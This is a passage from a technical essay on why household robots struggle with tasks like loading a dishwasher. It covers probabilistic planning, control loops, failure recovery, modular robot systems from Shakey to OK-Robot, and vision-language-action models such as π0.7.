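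Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that there is coffee in the mug and moves its camera to look inside. Its software reports coffee 90% of the time when there is some and 20% of the time when the mug is empty. If it reports coffee, the probability rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. If it reports an empty mug, the probability falls to about 5%. A module that passed on only "coffee" or "empty" would leave out that the first report is much less trustworthy than the second.

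The solution to a POMDP is a policy that gives the best action for every possible belief, taking into account everything that might follow. A robot following this policy would look into the mug only if the result could change what it did next and was worth the time. In principle, the robot would no longer treat guesses as facts, because it would keep every possibility in its belief.

Nobody can compute this policy exactly for a kitchen. If each of five dishes can be in 100 places and either clean or dirty, there are 200^5 states, or 320 billion, before counting the coffee, the chairs or the robot's joints. Lauri and colleagues consider exact methods suitable for up to a few dozen states. Looking ahead is also hard, because a 20-step job with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step can unfold in 100^20, or 10^40, ways. Kurniawati (2021) notes in *Partially Observable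 Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, and no known algorithm for PSPACE-hard problems stays fast as the problem grows.

Approximations do much better. Kurniawati attributes the breakthrough to a method that considers only a sample of possible beliefs. It found good policies for a problem with 870 states, although this took about 50 hours. Later methods handle far larger problems, and she considers them practical for many realistic robotics tasks. Pajarinen and Kyrki ran their own approximate planner on a real robot and found that planning several moves ahead improved the results. But they planned only at the level of "move this cup into the dishwasher" and left the arm's movements to other software, so the planner had incomplete information about what might go wrong during a grasp.

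Simplifying a POMDP to reduce computation can remove its ability to plan for gathering information, which is what makes it useful. One common simplification assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. Lauri and colleagues explain that this works poorly for tasks where success depends on gathering information. A robot using it would never look into the mug to check what is inside, because its planner assumes that the uncertainty will soon be gone anyway. People clear tables without solving a POMDP exactly, so the difficulty of solving one does not make a capable household robot impossible, but designers must decide which uncertainties their robot can safely ignore.

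### Contact is faster than planning

The parts of a robot also work at different speeds. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (Fabisch, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes deliberative control, which uses a model of the world and responds slowly and with a variable delay, from reactive control, which links sensing directly to movement. A planner or a language model may take several seconds to decide which dish to move next. Visual control is faster, and one neural network in the survey steered an arm from camera images 20 times a second. Force control commonly runs at around 1,000 cycles a second.

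These differences matter when the robot touches something. Suppose the arm is lowering the glass at ten centimetres a second when the glass touches a prong of the rack, and each further millimetre adds ten newtons of force. A force controller that runs 1,000 times a second can respond after a tenth of a millimetre, when the force is one newton. A visual controller that runs 20 times a second may not receive its next image until the arm has moved five millimetres and the force has reached 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. If a planner took two seconds to respond, the arm would travel 20 centimetres in that time.

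Delay also disrupts the correction. Suppose the hand is eight centimetres to the left of the glass and the controller always moves it by the full error shown in the latest image. With up-to-date images, the hand arrives in one move. If every image is one cycle old, the hand still arrives after the first move, but the next image still shows it eight centimetres to the left, so the controller moves it another eight centimetres to the right. The hand then keeps swinging from side to side without settling.

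The usual remedy is to make smaller corrections. If the controller removes a quarter of the visible error in each cycle, the hand gets within a centimetre after five cycles without overshooting. At 20 cycles a second, this takes a quarter of a second. That is fast enough for a glass standing on a table, but a plate that slips out of the hand falls about 30 centimetres in that time.

Some learned policies can succeed more often when they carry out several movements before using a new image. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that the accumulation of small errors explained only part of this improvement. A larger factor was whether the expert who provided the training examples had acted only on what was visible at each moment.

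Engineers therefore run several loops at once, with fast ones for contact and slow ones for planning. Kasaei and colleagues describe this combination as a common design for service robots. It protects the glass, but the loops can end up using different information about the kitchen. The force controller may stop the arm because the glass has hit a prong, while the planner's data still shows the glass going into its slot. Unless the controller sends the planner an update, the planner will send the command to open the hand.

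### Noticing and recovering from failure

A robot with feedback can correct small errors before they become failures and repeat a step that went wrong, so the multiplication argument is too pessimistic if it treats every error as final. Ciocarlie and colleagues' robot lifted unfamiliar objects in 60 of 68 attempts when it executed each grasp without feedback, and in 66 of 68 when it used touch to adjust its hand. Wang and colleagues' robot eventually completed 47% of its household tasks, more than the 41% that independent subtasks without retries would give. The improvement came from better guidance for the planner, a memory of earlier images, and corrections to the position of the base and hand, while the network for basic skills stayed the same.

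However, the retry calculation holds only if the robot notices every failure. If it notices only half of them and retries those, each step succeeds about 97.4% of the time, and the chance of clearing the table falls from 95% to 59%. Even 59% is optimistic, because an unnoticed failure can spoil the steps that follow. Suppose the robot lifts the soup bowl and the plate comes up with it, but the robot records only that it has moved the bowl. It then jams both into a space meant for one and returns to the table for a plate that is no longer there.

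*From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) recommends that a robot in doubt report a failure, because a false report of failure wastes at most its remaining retries, whereas after a false report of success it continues from a false assumption and nothing limits the damage. This advice is sensible for most steps, but a needless retry can break a fragile object, such as a glass that was already well placed.

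A robot can also use a failure it notices to choose what to do next. Suppose each dish needs one of two grips, depending on whether it is stuck to the table, and the robot's first guess is right 70% of the time. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) proves that in such cases, the maximum success rate of a robot that cannot detect its failures falls with every subtask. For five dishes the maximum is 0.7^5, or 17%, however skilfully the robot performs each grip. A robot that notices a failed grip can switch to the other grip.

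The robot has to remember such information to use it, which a policy that uses only the latest image cannot do. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a contest of simulated household tasks, gives the example of a robot holding a radio, a scene that looks the same at the beginning and end of the task.

After noticing a failure, the robot must find an action that leads back to a workable situation. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) treats this as a separate skill, which robots seldom learn from ordinary demonstrations because people mostly demonstrate tasks going well. The winning team in the household contest had the same problem because its training data contained only successful attempts. Srinivasa and colleagues' robot sometimes misjudged its arm's position and concluded that the arm was touching something. It recognised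 that something was wrong, but nobody had yet programmed a way to recover, so it asked a person to move the arm.

Retrying does not make a task reliable when the robot fails too often at one of the skills involved. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, a robot put strawberries into a blender with a 30% chance of success per attempt. With three independent attempts per strawberry, that chance rises to 66%. A recipe with two strawberries and several easier steps would then succeed an estimated 34% of the time, and one with six strawberries only 6%.

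A robot also cannot undo every failure that it notices. It can often move a misplaced mug again, but it cannot repair a glass that it has dropped and broken. Wang and colleagues' additions reduced planning failures from 17 to one and driving and positioning failures from 21 to five, but manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47, partly because the robot now reached later stages of tasks that it had previously failed early. Most of the remaining manipulation failures were misplaced objects, objects dropped on the way and collisions that disturbed the scene.

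## How far did robots built from separate modules get?

Engineers have usually combined perception, planning and manipulation by writing a separate program for each and fixing in advance what information passes between them. This modular design goes back to Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972. Half a century later, a robot with much the same structure tried to fetch objects in New York homes and succeeded a little more than half the time.

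### The parts of a modular robot

In the usual arrangement, a detector finds objects in the camera images, and a map stores their positions along with the walls and furniture. A symbolic planner chooses the steps, such as opening the dishwasher and then picking up the bowl. For each step, a grasp planner proposes ways to hold the object, and a motion planner looks for a path that moves the arm without hitting anything. An executive program starts each step, checks the result and selects a response if the step fails.

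Ciocarlie and colleagues' software for the two-armed PR2 shows how much work can go into a single grasp. It found the tabletop in the robot's three-dimensional measurements and treated each separate cluster of points above it as an object. For each object in its database, a simulator had run for about four hours and found an average of 600 stable grasps. For an unfamiliar object, the software lined the hand up with the object's main axes, from above or from the side, and aimed for the middle. It then discarded any grasp that would make the hand or arm hit something, or for which it found no path. If an obstacle appeared while the arm was moving, the controller stopped the arm and the software planned again.

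### Planning the five dishes

A step that looks sensible may be physically impossible, so task and motion planning searches for the steps and the movements together. The five dishes show how this works.

A symbolic planner represents the kitchen as a list of facts, such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the door is shut". It needs only three actions for the dishes. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them. STRIPS, SRI's planner for Shakey, worked this way, and *Semisentient Robots* (Seabra Lopes and Connell, 2001) still described robot planning in these terms three decades later.

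| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open the dishwasher | The hand is empty; the door is shut | The door is open |
| Pick up a dish | The hand is empty; nothing is on the dish | The hand holds the dish; the dish is no longer where it was |
| Put a dish in a slot | The hand holds the dish; the door is open; the slot is free | The dish is in the slot; the slot is no longer free; the hand is empty |

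The planner searches for a sequence of actions that gets all five dishes into the dishwasher. If it begins with picking up the mug, it reaches a dead end, because the robot can't put the mug into a shut dishwasher or open the door with a full hand. The planner goes back and opens the door first. It also finds that the robot must move the bowl before the plate, because the bowl is sitting on the plate, even though nobody programmed that order.

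The list of facts leaves out the shapes of objects. Suppose the lower rack has three slots, and the oval serving dish is wide enough to overlap the slots on either side of its own. The upper rack has six places for the bowl, the mug and the glass. The planner generates a plan to open the door, put the serving dish in the middle slot, put the bowl and then the mug in the upper rack, put the plate in the left slot and finish with the glass. All the preconditions hold because nothing has been placed in the left slot, even though the serving dish overlaps it.

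Before the robot moves, the software checks that each step is geometrically possible. It needs to find a place for the base to stand, a grasp, joint angles that put the hand in the right position and a path for the arm. It finds all of these for the serving dish, the bowl and the mug. But the plate would have to pass through the edge of the serving dish however the robot held it, so the software rejects that step. It tries the right slot and gets the same result. It then has to backtrack, undoing an earlier choice and searching again from there.

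The simplest method undoes the latest choice first, so it moves the mug to another place in the upper rack and tries the plate again. Moving the mug doesn't help, but the software cannot detect this. The bowl and the mug can occupy the six upper places in 6 × 5 = 30 ways, and for each the software tries the plate in two slots, so the plate fails 60 times before the planner moves the serving dish. With 600 stored grasps for a plate, that could mean testing 36,000 grasps. A better planner records what the plate collided with. After two failures, it can go directly to moving the serving dish to the left slot, which leaves the right slot clear for the plate.

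When a motion planner finds no path, it is often unclear whether one exists. The planner that Srinivasa and colleagues built for their household robot, HERB, tries random arm movements and keeps those that avoid obstacles and obey rules such as holding a cup level. They proved that, given enough time, the search will explore every permitted part of the arm's range. But if there is no path, the search can go on forever, so the software needs a time limit and will sometimes reject a step that the arm could have carried out.

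HERB also had a planner that cleared obstacles by working backwards. To fetch a can from the back of a shelf, it worked out the space that the arm and the can would sweep through. If a large box stood in that space, the planner added a push to move the box, worked out the space needed for the push, and continued until nothing was in the way. Because it reserved extra room to allow for uncertainty about each object's position, it could quickly run out of room on a crowded shelf.

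### Shakey and its successors

Shakey already had most of this structure. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes five levels. The vehicle and its radio links were at the bottom, with simple commands such as ROLL and TILT above them. The third level consisted of ready-made routines for tasks such as pushing a box, and these routines could correct some of their own errors. STRIPS arranged the routines into plans (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), and an executive called PLANEX carried the plans out. According to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, PLANEX tracked the state of the world and compared it with the preconditions of the remaining steps.

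SRI designed Shakey's surroundings to be easy for it to see. The objects were blocks and wedges in plain red, grey or white, the lighting nearly eliminated shadows, and the floor tiles had no visible markings. The researchers first used black paint for contrast, but switched to red because black reflected too little light for the range-finder. Shakey had no arm and moved boxes by driving into them. From the start, SRI had ruled out extensive research on visual recognition and treated the engineering of limbs and delicate grasping as irrelevant to the project. The researchers judged that their first step towards general vision was "very small indeed". Shakey showed that a machine could plan, act and recover from some mistakes, but it left most problems of perception and manipulation for later work.

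The same methods worked badly in less orderly places. Seabra Lopes and Connell report that robots of this kind were slow, because they processed information one stage at a time and had to keep a large model of the world up to date. They were also brittle, because their software treated the model as correct and complete, so they tended to carry on as before even after something had changed.

By 2010, better sensors and faster computers had made it possible for robots to handle household objects. In a test of the whole PR2 system, the robot tried to move each of 15 objects around a table twice and succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. At a robotics conference that year, it often ran for 30 minutes to an hour without a failed grasp, picking up shoes, apples, keys and hats that spectators handed over. But it worked at a table, and in the test the researchers presented objects in groups of three with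 gaps between them, because the software could not tell touching objects apart. It also couldn't choose a grasp to suit a purpose, such as holding a pitcher by its handle.

HERB did a longer job at an Intel open house in September 2010. It took a full bottle from a counter, offered it to the audience, asked for empty bottles in return and weighed each one to check that it was empty. It then dropped the empties into a recycling bin and put full bottles back on the counter. HERB kept this up for about six hours among visitors who walked into its path and held its arm. It needed human help two or three times an hour and almost always asked for it. This was impressive reliability for 2010, but only on one job, for which the researchers had written and debugged the sequence of behaviours in advance.

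Two contests in 2015 tested modular robots outside the home. In Amazon's Picking Challenge, robots had to take particular items from the bins of a warehouse shelf without human help, but the teams knew beforehand which items might appear. In the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, organised by the US Defense Department's research agency, robots drove a vehicle, opened a door, turned a valve and climbed stairs on a mock disaster site. Remote operators guided them over a deliberately poor connection, and several robots still fell over. Completing the course was a feat of engineering, but the operators' help makes it weak evidence of autonomy.

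### What happened at RoboCup@Home

RoboCup@Home, an annual contest since 2006, comes closer to the dishwasher problem. Robots do household tasks in a mock apartment that the teams first see when they arrive. In *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*, Matamoros, Seib and Paulus (2018) reviewed the contest's first eleven years, drawing partly on their own experience as competitors and referees.

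From 2008, each test consisted of a sequence of goals, and a robot had to complete each goal before attempting the next. A team with excellent manipulation software could therefore go home without having shown it if its robot failed an earlier goal. By 2013, performance had declined, and some robots were failing at tasks that the organisers had considered more or less solved. Robots often scored nothing because they did not detect that the front door had opened or because they misrecognised the command, and loose USB connectors made this worse.

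In 2015, the organisers began testing abilities such as navigation and object recognition more or less separately. They gave each robot three attempts and averaged the best two. Scores rose in 2016, but results got worse on tests that required robots to combine abilities. The new rules also let robots receive help or skip a goal, and teams responded by collecting easy points. In the 2017 test of putting away groceries, practically no team tried to move any object, and in the league that allowed any hardware, every team skipped opening the cupboard door. Overall scores that year were the lowest in the contest's history, partly because the organisers had made several tasks harder and split the contest into three leagues.

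Even the objects that robots did handle were easy. A robot had to recognise at most 25, most weighed between 75 and 950 grams, and they stood within five centimetres of the table's edge. NimbRo, Behnke's team, had shown a robot pouring pancake mix into a pan in its final demonstration in 2011, but Matamoros and colleagues found no serious attempt at pouring in the regular tests after 2014. Teams choose what to show in a demonstration, which is one reason videos of a skill can appear years before robots use it reliably.

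### HomeRobot

Detectors improved greatly, and by 2023 a robot could use networks trained on large collections of images and text to look for almost anything a person could name. Yenamandra, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *HomeRobot*, tested whether such detectors were enough for a basic household errand. A robot had to find a named object in an unfamiliar home, pick it up and put it on a named piece of furniture. The team built two versions of the software, one mostly with hand-written rules and one with skills learned by reinforcement learning, and ran each 20 times in a three-room test apartment. The rule-based version succeeded three times and the learned version four times.

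Of the 33 failures, 12 happened while the robot was finding the object, 12 while it was picking the object up, four while it was finding the destination and five while it was putting the object down. Most failures happened before the robot was holding anything, so it had few chances to fail at the later stages.

Simulation also let Yenamandra and colleagues measure how much of the trouble came from perception, by comparing a real detector with perfect labels that identified exactly what each part of the image showed. The fully learned version completed 0.4% of its tasks with the detector and 14.8% with perfect labels. Perception was therefore a very large problem, but with perfect labels more than 85% of attempts still failed, even though the simulation did not model the contact between gripper and object. In these runs, the robot reached the destination with the object in about half of all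 attempts, but then usually failed to put it down properly.

A contest on the same task attracted 61 teams. The winner completed 27 of 250 simulated tasks (10.8%), while the organisers' best software completed two (0.8%) (Yenamandra, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes*). The organisers' software ran through its four skills in order and never retried, whereas the best entries detected errors, tried again, and connected perception more closely to decisions. The winning team also found that the detector could assign high confidence to the wrong piece of furniture, so passing confidence values between modules is less helpful than it sounds.

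The three best teams then had three trials each on a real robot. The winner succeeded once, which later papers quote as a 33% success rate. The organisers considered the simulation a good guide to these results. However, their own reinforcement-learning software, which had failed every simulated task in the final round, succeeded in two of its three real trials, though three trials each are too few to rank the systems.

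### OK-Robot in ten homes

*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) provided a better test, with 171 pick-and-drop tasks in ten homes, using objects found there. A person first filmed the room with an iPhone for less than a minute. Software turned the film into a map and gave each small region a description that could be compared with a phrase such as "green water bottle". The robot drove to the best match, a grasp network called AnyGrasp proposed ways to hold the object, and another network discarded grasps on other objects. The robot had no training data from these homes or objects, and on average it finished its first task within ten minutes of arriving.

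OK-Robot succeeded in 58.5% of the tasks. When the researchers cleared away clutter, moved objects to accessible places and left out ambiguous or unsuitable ones, the rate rose to 82.4%. Liu and colleagues describe their result as nearly 1.8 times the performance of earlier work, but this comparison appears to use the 33% success rate from the HomeRobot contest, which was one success in three trials. The contest robots also had to explore the apartment, while OK-Robot started with a map.

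The robot failed to find the right object in about 15% of the original tasks and failed at manipulation in about 25%. It seldom failed to drop the object in the right place. After the final round of tidying, the failure rates fell to 4% for finding and 13% for manipulation, so much of the difficulty came from ordinary mess.

The detailed causes only partly support the claim that the hard part is combining the modules. Some failures did come from how the modules worked together. AnyGrasp took no account of the robot's body, so it sometimes proposed a grasp that the arm could not reach. It also had not been trained on this robot's gripper. The arm approached every object along a similar straight path and sometimes hit something, because no module planned a way around obstacles. But testing the parts alone would have revealed other failures. Across all rounds, the most common single cause was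 retrieving the wrong object from the map, at 9.3%. The software failed to find a "grey eye glass box" but succeeded with "grey eyeglass box". Hardware problems accounted for another 7.5%, and some objects were too heavy for the arm.

OK-Robot also could not detect or correct errors, so a failure at any stage ended the task, and the chance of failure grew with each stage. It never updated its map after the first scan, which made failures more likely. Engineers know how to address both problems, so a modular design could do better than 58.5%.

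### What modules do well and badly

Separate modules can guarantee some things about a robot whatever the rest of its software does. On HERB, separate safety components limited the force of the arm and the speed of its joints, and neither the planner nor a human operator could override them. Such guarantees are narrow, since a force limit may protect someone's hand but does not stop the robot from dropping a glass. A robot following a path that is free of collisions on its map can also still hit something if the map is wrong.

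It is also fairly easy to find out why a modular robot failed. Liu and colleagues could trace failures to particular parts and compare replacements. In their laboratory, AnyGrasp did almost 50% better than the next best method, a simple rule for grasping from above, which did better than two other learned grasp models. A symbolic planner can also make failures clearer to the owner. In *Desiderata for Planning Systems in General-Purpose Service Robots* (2019), Walker, Jiang and colleagues want a robot to be able to explain how the kitchen differed from what it had expected when planning.

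A third advantage is that a modular robot needs little data from each new place. The PR2 lifted unfamiliar objects without practising on them first, and OK-Robot needed only a short film of the new home. But OK-Robot's networks had already learned from large datasets, so its design only reduced the robot data needed from the new home.

The design works worst where nobody can write down a good model. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid plate, but a napkin modeled as a grid of 10 by 10 points needs 300, and they change whenever the robot's hand touches it. People told Matamoros and colleagues that they wanted robots to iron and fold clothes, but the contest mostly used small objects of regular shape.

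Contact causes similar trouble for rigid objects. The action "pick up a dish" assumes that the bowl will separate from the plate. If dried soup holds them together, the planner's list of facts is wrong from then on. HERB's designers did model pushing, but their plans ran without feedback. Many planners also treat anything missing from their list as false, which Walker and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. If the detector misses a vase, such a planner makes plans as if the vase were not there. Planners that reason about uncertainty avoid this, but in 2019 Walker and colleagues still expected them to make a robot slower to respond.

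All of this takes a great deal of engineering. Srinivasa and colleagues found it easy to describe the permitted hand positions for one task, but tedious for many. OK-Robot needed hand-made rules for where to stand, how high to hold an object before dropping it and which grasps to prefer. It favoured horizontal grasps, for example, because they tolerated small errors in the calibration between camera and arm. Learning did not automatically remove this work. Teams in the HomeRobot contest that used reinforcement learning had great difficulty tuning the rewards, and the organisers saw no sign that the method saved effort.

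### The case for keeping the modules

Defenders of the modular design can reply that engineers should replace weak modules with learned ones and keep the structure around them. The 2026 experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues in simulated kitchens support this view. Their system used a language model to plan and a learned network to carry out basic skills. Their additions to the system raised the number of household tasks it completed from 19 to 47 out of 100, without any change to that network. The most useful addition checked whether the target was within reach and moved the base if it was not. Task and motion planning does the same check before the robot sets off.

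A robot of this kind can gain new abilities when someone supplies a better detector or planner, and its designers can keep the force limits and geometric checks. It also doesn't have to learn from examples what engineers can already calculate, such as whether a plate will fit between two others. These are good reasons to keep some modules, but nearly all the remaining failures in those experiments were in manipulation. A better planner can improve the hand's starting position, but the robot also needs to control what happens after its fingers touch the plate, where hand-written models are weakest.

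## How does a single learned model turn images and words into movement?

If a network can learn from examples how a plate behaves between a robot's fingers, engineers don't have to write a model of that behavior. Vision-language-action models apply learning from examples to the whole task. Each is a neural network that takes in camera images and a text instruction and outputs the robot's movements, without a separate detector, grasp planner or motion planner.

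Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to output robot actions directly. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she was not in the robot data, so the model must have recognised her from its training on internet data.

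Figure, Unitree and Nvidia also use models of this kind, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*. The US start-up Physical Intelligence has described its own models in detail. It released its first general-purpose policy, π0, in October 2024. π0.5 followed in April 2025 and could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. π∗0.6, released in November 2025, learned from its own attempts. π0.7, released in April 2026, combines most of these ideas.

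### From image to motor command

When a robot running π0.7 reaches for the glass on the kitchen table, the model receives images from up to four cameras: one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. The wrist cameras help because a closing hand often hides the object from the front camera. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with two connected parts. The larger one, the backbone, has about four billion weights and started out as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text. It converts the images and the instruction into a large set of internal numbers. The smaller part, the action expert, has 860 million weights and uses these numbers to produce the movement.

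The action expert produces a sequence of 50 commands, called an action chunk, all at once. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on newer images. A simple controller drives each joint towards its commanded position.

The robot needs a command every 20 milliseconds, but the network takes 38 milliseconds to run in its simplest configuration and up to 127 with all its inputs. Because each run produces a chunk of several commands, the arm can follow the old chunk while the network computes the next one. During training, Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that each new chunk would smoothly continue the movement already under way.

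### Choosing one good movement out of several

Two people clearing the same table may reach for a glass behind a mug, one going around the mug on the left and the other on the right. A network trained to minimise its average error would tend to choose a path between the two and steer the hand into the mug. Flow matching avoids this by learning to turn random numbers into one complete movement.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, explain the training. The software takes a demonstrated chunk, a, and blends it with random noise, ω:

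x_η = η·a + (1 − η)·ω

Here η runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). For a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers, a chunk of 50 commands contains 700 numbers, and the software blends each with its own random number. The network receives the blend x_η, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference between a and ω, which is the direction the noise has to move to become the demonstrated chunk.

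For example, if the demonstrated value of a joint angle is 10 degrees and the noise is −2, the blend at η = 0.25 is 1 degree. The correct direction is 10 − (−2) = 12, and following it for the remaining three quarters of the way gives 1 + 0.75 × 12 = 10 degrees. When the robot is working, there is no demonstrated value, so the software starts from pure noise and follows the network's predicted direction in five steps. One random start may lead to a movement that passes the mug on the left and another to a movement on the right, but neither should end up in the middle.

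### Memory, labels and pictures of the goal

π0.7 also uses a few past observations. Each camera contributes up to six past frames, one second apart, which the software compresses so that they take up no more room than a single image. Ai and colleagues tested this with jobs that a robot without memory would get wrong, such as putting exactly two scoops of beans in a coffee grinder. π0.7 did as well as earlier models with memory that the company had fine-tuned for such jobs, or better. But a few seconds of images would not tell the robot that there was coffee in a mug it looked into a minute ago.

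The prompt also describes how a job should be done. Each training example is labeled with its length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. These labels make it possible to train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to be clumsy. Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models on laundry data, four with labels and four without. As they added lower-quality demonstrations, the models with labels kept improving, while those without could get worse.

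An instruction like "open the fridge door" leaves out physical details such as how to grip the handle. A second network, with 14 billion weights, therefore generates subgoal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see at the end of the current step. π0.7 then has to produce a movement that leads from the current view to the generated one. Generating the images takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 processors, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. It gets new images when the step changes or after four seconds.

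A third network, built like π0.7 itself, can split a job into steps and output them as text. So the "single model" is one network for movement with two optional helper networks, and the line between learned and modular designs is less sharp than the name suggests. Other researchers are trying to build the helpers' functions into the main network. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to generate future images, three-dimensional shapes and movements together. In the team's own tests, it did up to six times as well as the strongest alternatives on precise two-handed tasks.

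### Why imitation drifts

The basic training method for all these models is imitation learning. People teleoperate robots through tasks, and the network learns to reproduce the demonstrated movements. Amin and colleagues started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

Skilled operators mostly keep the robot's hand where it should be, so the demonstrations contain few examples of the hand being two centimetres off. If a small error puts it there, the network has little data to guide its next movement, which is likely to be worse and to take the hand even further from the positions in the data.

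A simple calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose a policy makes T decisions during a job, and each is wrong with probability ε as long as the situation resembles the training data. If the robot always recovers at once, it makes εT wrong decisions on average. In the worst case it never recovers, so every decision after the first error is wrong too. An error at the first decision then spoils all T decisions, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The average number of wrong decisions is at most

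ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This bound grows with the square of the job's length. A robot that starts a new chunk every half second makes 600 decisions in five minutes. With ε = 0.001, it would make 0.6 wrong decisions on average if it always recovered, and up to 180 if it never did. Doubling the job to ten minutes doubles the first figure to 1.2 and quadruples the second to about 720.

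Real robots fall somewhere between these extremes, since a hand that is slightly out of position can often still pick up the mug. Where they fall depends on whether the training data includes examples of recovering from errors.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

The most direct remedy is to let the policy run and have a person take over when it goes wrong. The corrections start from the situations where the policy fails, so the next round of training covers those situations. Amin and colleagues did this for π∗0.6, but they did not expect it to be enough. Takeovers disrupt the robot's work, and operators' corrections vary in quality and do little to make the robot faster. The researchers therefore combined corrections with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts, in a method they call Recap.

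Someone first labels each attempt a success or a failure. A separate value network then learns to estimate, from the images at any moment, how many steps remain until success, with a heavy penalty for failure. Suppose it estimates that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps, and 20 steps later it estimates 70. The robot got 30 steps closer in 20 steps, so it did 10 steps better than expected. If the later estimate is 95 instead, perhaps because the shirt slipped, the robot did 15 steps worse than expected.

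This difference is called the advantage. The software marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and negative otherwise, but it always marks human corrections as positive. The policy then trains on all the actions, with the mark as part of its text input. When the robot is working, the mark is always set to positive. The quality labels in π0.7 extend this method.

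Recap more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour for espresso and for folding varied laundry, compared with a version trained on demonstrations but not on its own attempts. It also cut failures by about half. On every task except the varied laundry, π∗0.6 succeeded more than 90% of the time. It made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

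The experiments do not show how much of this came from less drift. Recap also made the robot faster, and most failures on the box-assembly task came from running out of time. Even so, a robot that can work for hours must be recovering from many of its small errors, whereas the worst-case calculation assumes it never recovers.

π∗0.6 still did not learn on the job as a person would. People judged the attempts, corrected some of them and reset the scene after each one. Engineers collected a batch of several hundred attempts and retrained the model, starting each time from the original general version because this kept it from drifting over successive rounds. Each finished model was a specialist in one kind of task.

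The company trained π0.7, a single model, on data that included the specialist models' recorded attempts. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates at laundry, espresso and boxes without further training for any of these tasks, and it was faster at the varied laundry and the boxes. Performance fell when Ai and colleagues left out recordings of robots' autonomous attempts, so π0.7's skill with an espresso machine depends a good deal on what earlier models did.

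### Shirts, strange rooms and an air fryer

π0.7's more surprising results are on tasks that no specialist had practised for it. In one test it folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are industrial arms much heavier and longer than the ones the company usually uses. The training data included shirt folding with the smaller arms, and other tasks with the UR5e, but no laundry folding with the UR5e.

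Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded a shirt with these arms. Each operator had three attempts and no warm-up. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average. With subgoal images, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and completed 85.6% of the task on average.

This result is impressive, but it does not show that the robot folds as well as a person. The people were working through unfamiliar machinery and would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice. With only 30 attempts, the human score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The published score also doesn't fit 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%, so the count must have been slightly different. Every shirt started flat on the table, so the robot did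 not have to pull one out of a basket and spread it.

The second test took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received a sequence of three to six instructions to tidy objects, open furniture or wipe up spills. π0.7 followed far more instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. However, the score counts individual instructions rather than completed sequences, and somebody had already divided the job into steps. If the steps were independent, a robot that followed each instruction 90% of the time would complete a sequence of six 53% of the time.

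Ai and colleagues also tested whether the robot was following the instruction or just doing what it usually did in such a scene. In the training data, robots put dishes in a dish bin and rubbish in the trash. Earlier models struggled when told to do the reverse, while π0.7 did much better. It was also better at interpreting unusual descriptions, such as "the object I would use to eat soup".

In the best-known test, the robot had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) acknowledges that, given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person coached it aloud, one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then used the recorded instructions to train the network that splits a job into steps, and the robot could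 load the air fryer by itself about as well as it had with a coach.

Nobody had to teleoperate the robot to teach it this task, so adding new tasks could take far less work. But the robot mainly learned the order of the steps, each of which it could already perform when told to. This kind of coaching would not help with a step the robot could not physically perform. The scored task ended when the robot closed the air fryer, so it did not include setting the temperature or checking whether the potato was done.

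### How new were the new tasks?

Physical Intelligence presents these results as early signs of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar skills in ways that do not appear in the training data. Language models do this routinely. For example, a model that can translate into French and write a computer data format can produce a French translation in that format, even without an example in its training data. If robots could do the same, developers would not have to collect demonstrations for every combination of task, object and room.

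To support the claim, the researchers have to show the combinations were new. They counted a task as unseen if they had not deliberately collected robot data for it, and they did not train π0.7 on autonomous attempts from their generalisation tests. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because a large dataset can contain something very similar to an unseen task by accident.

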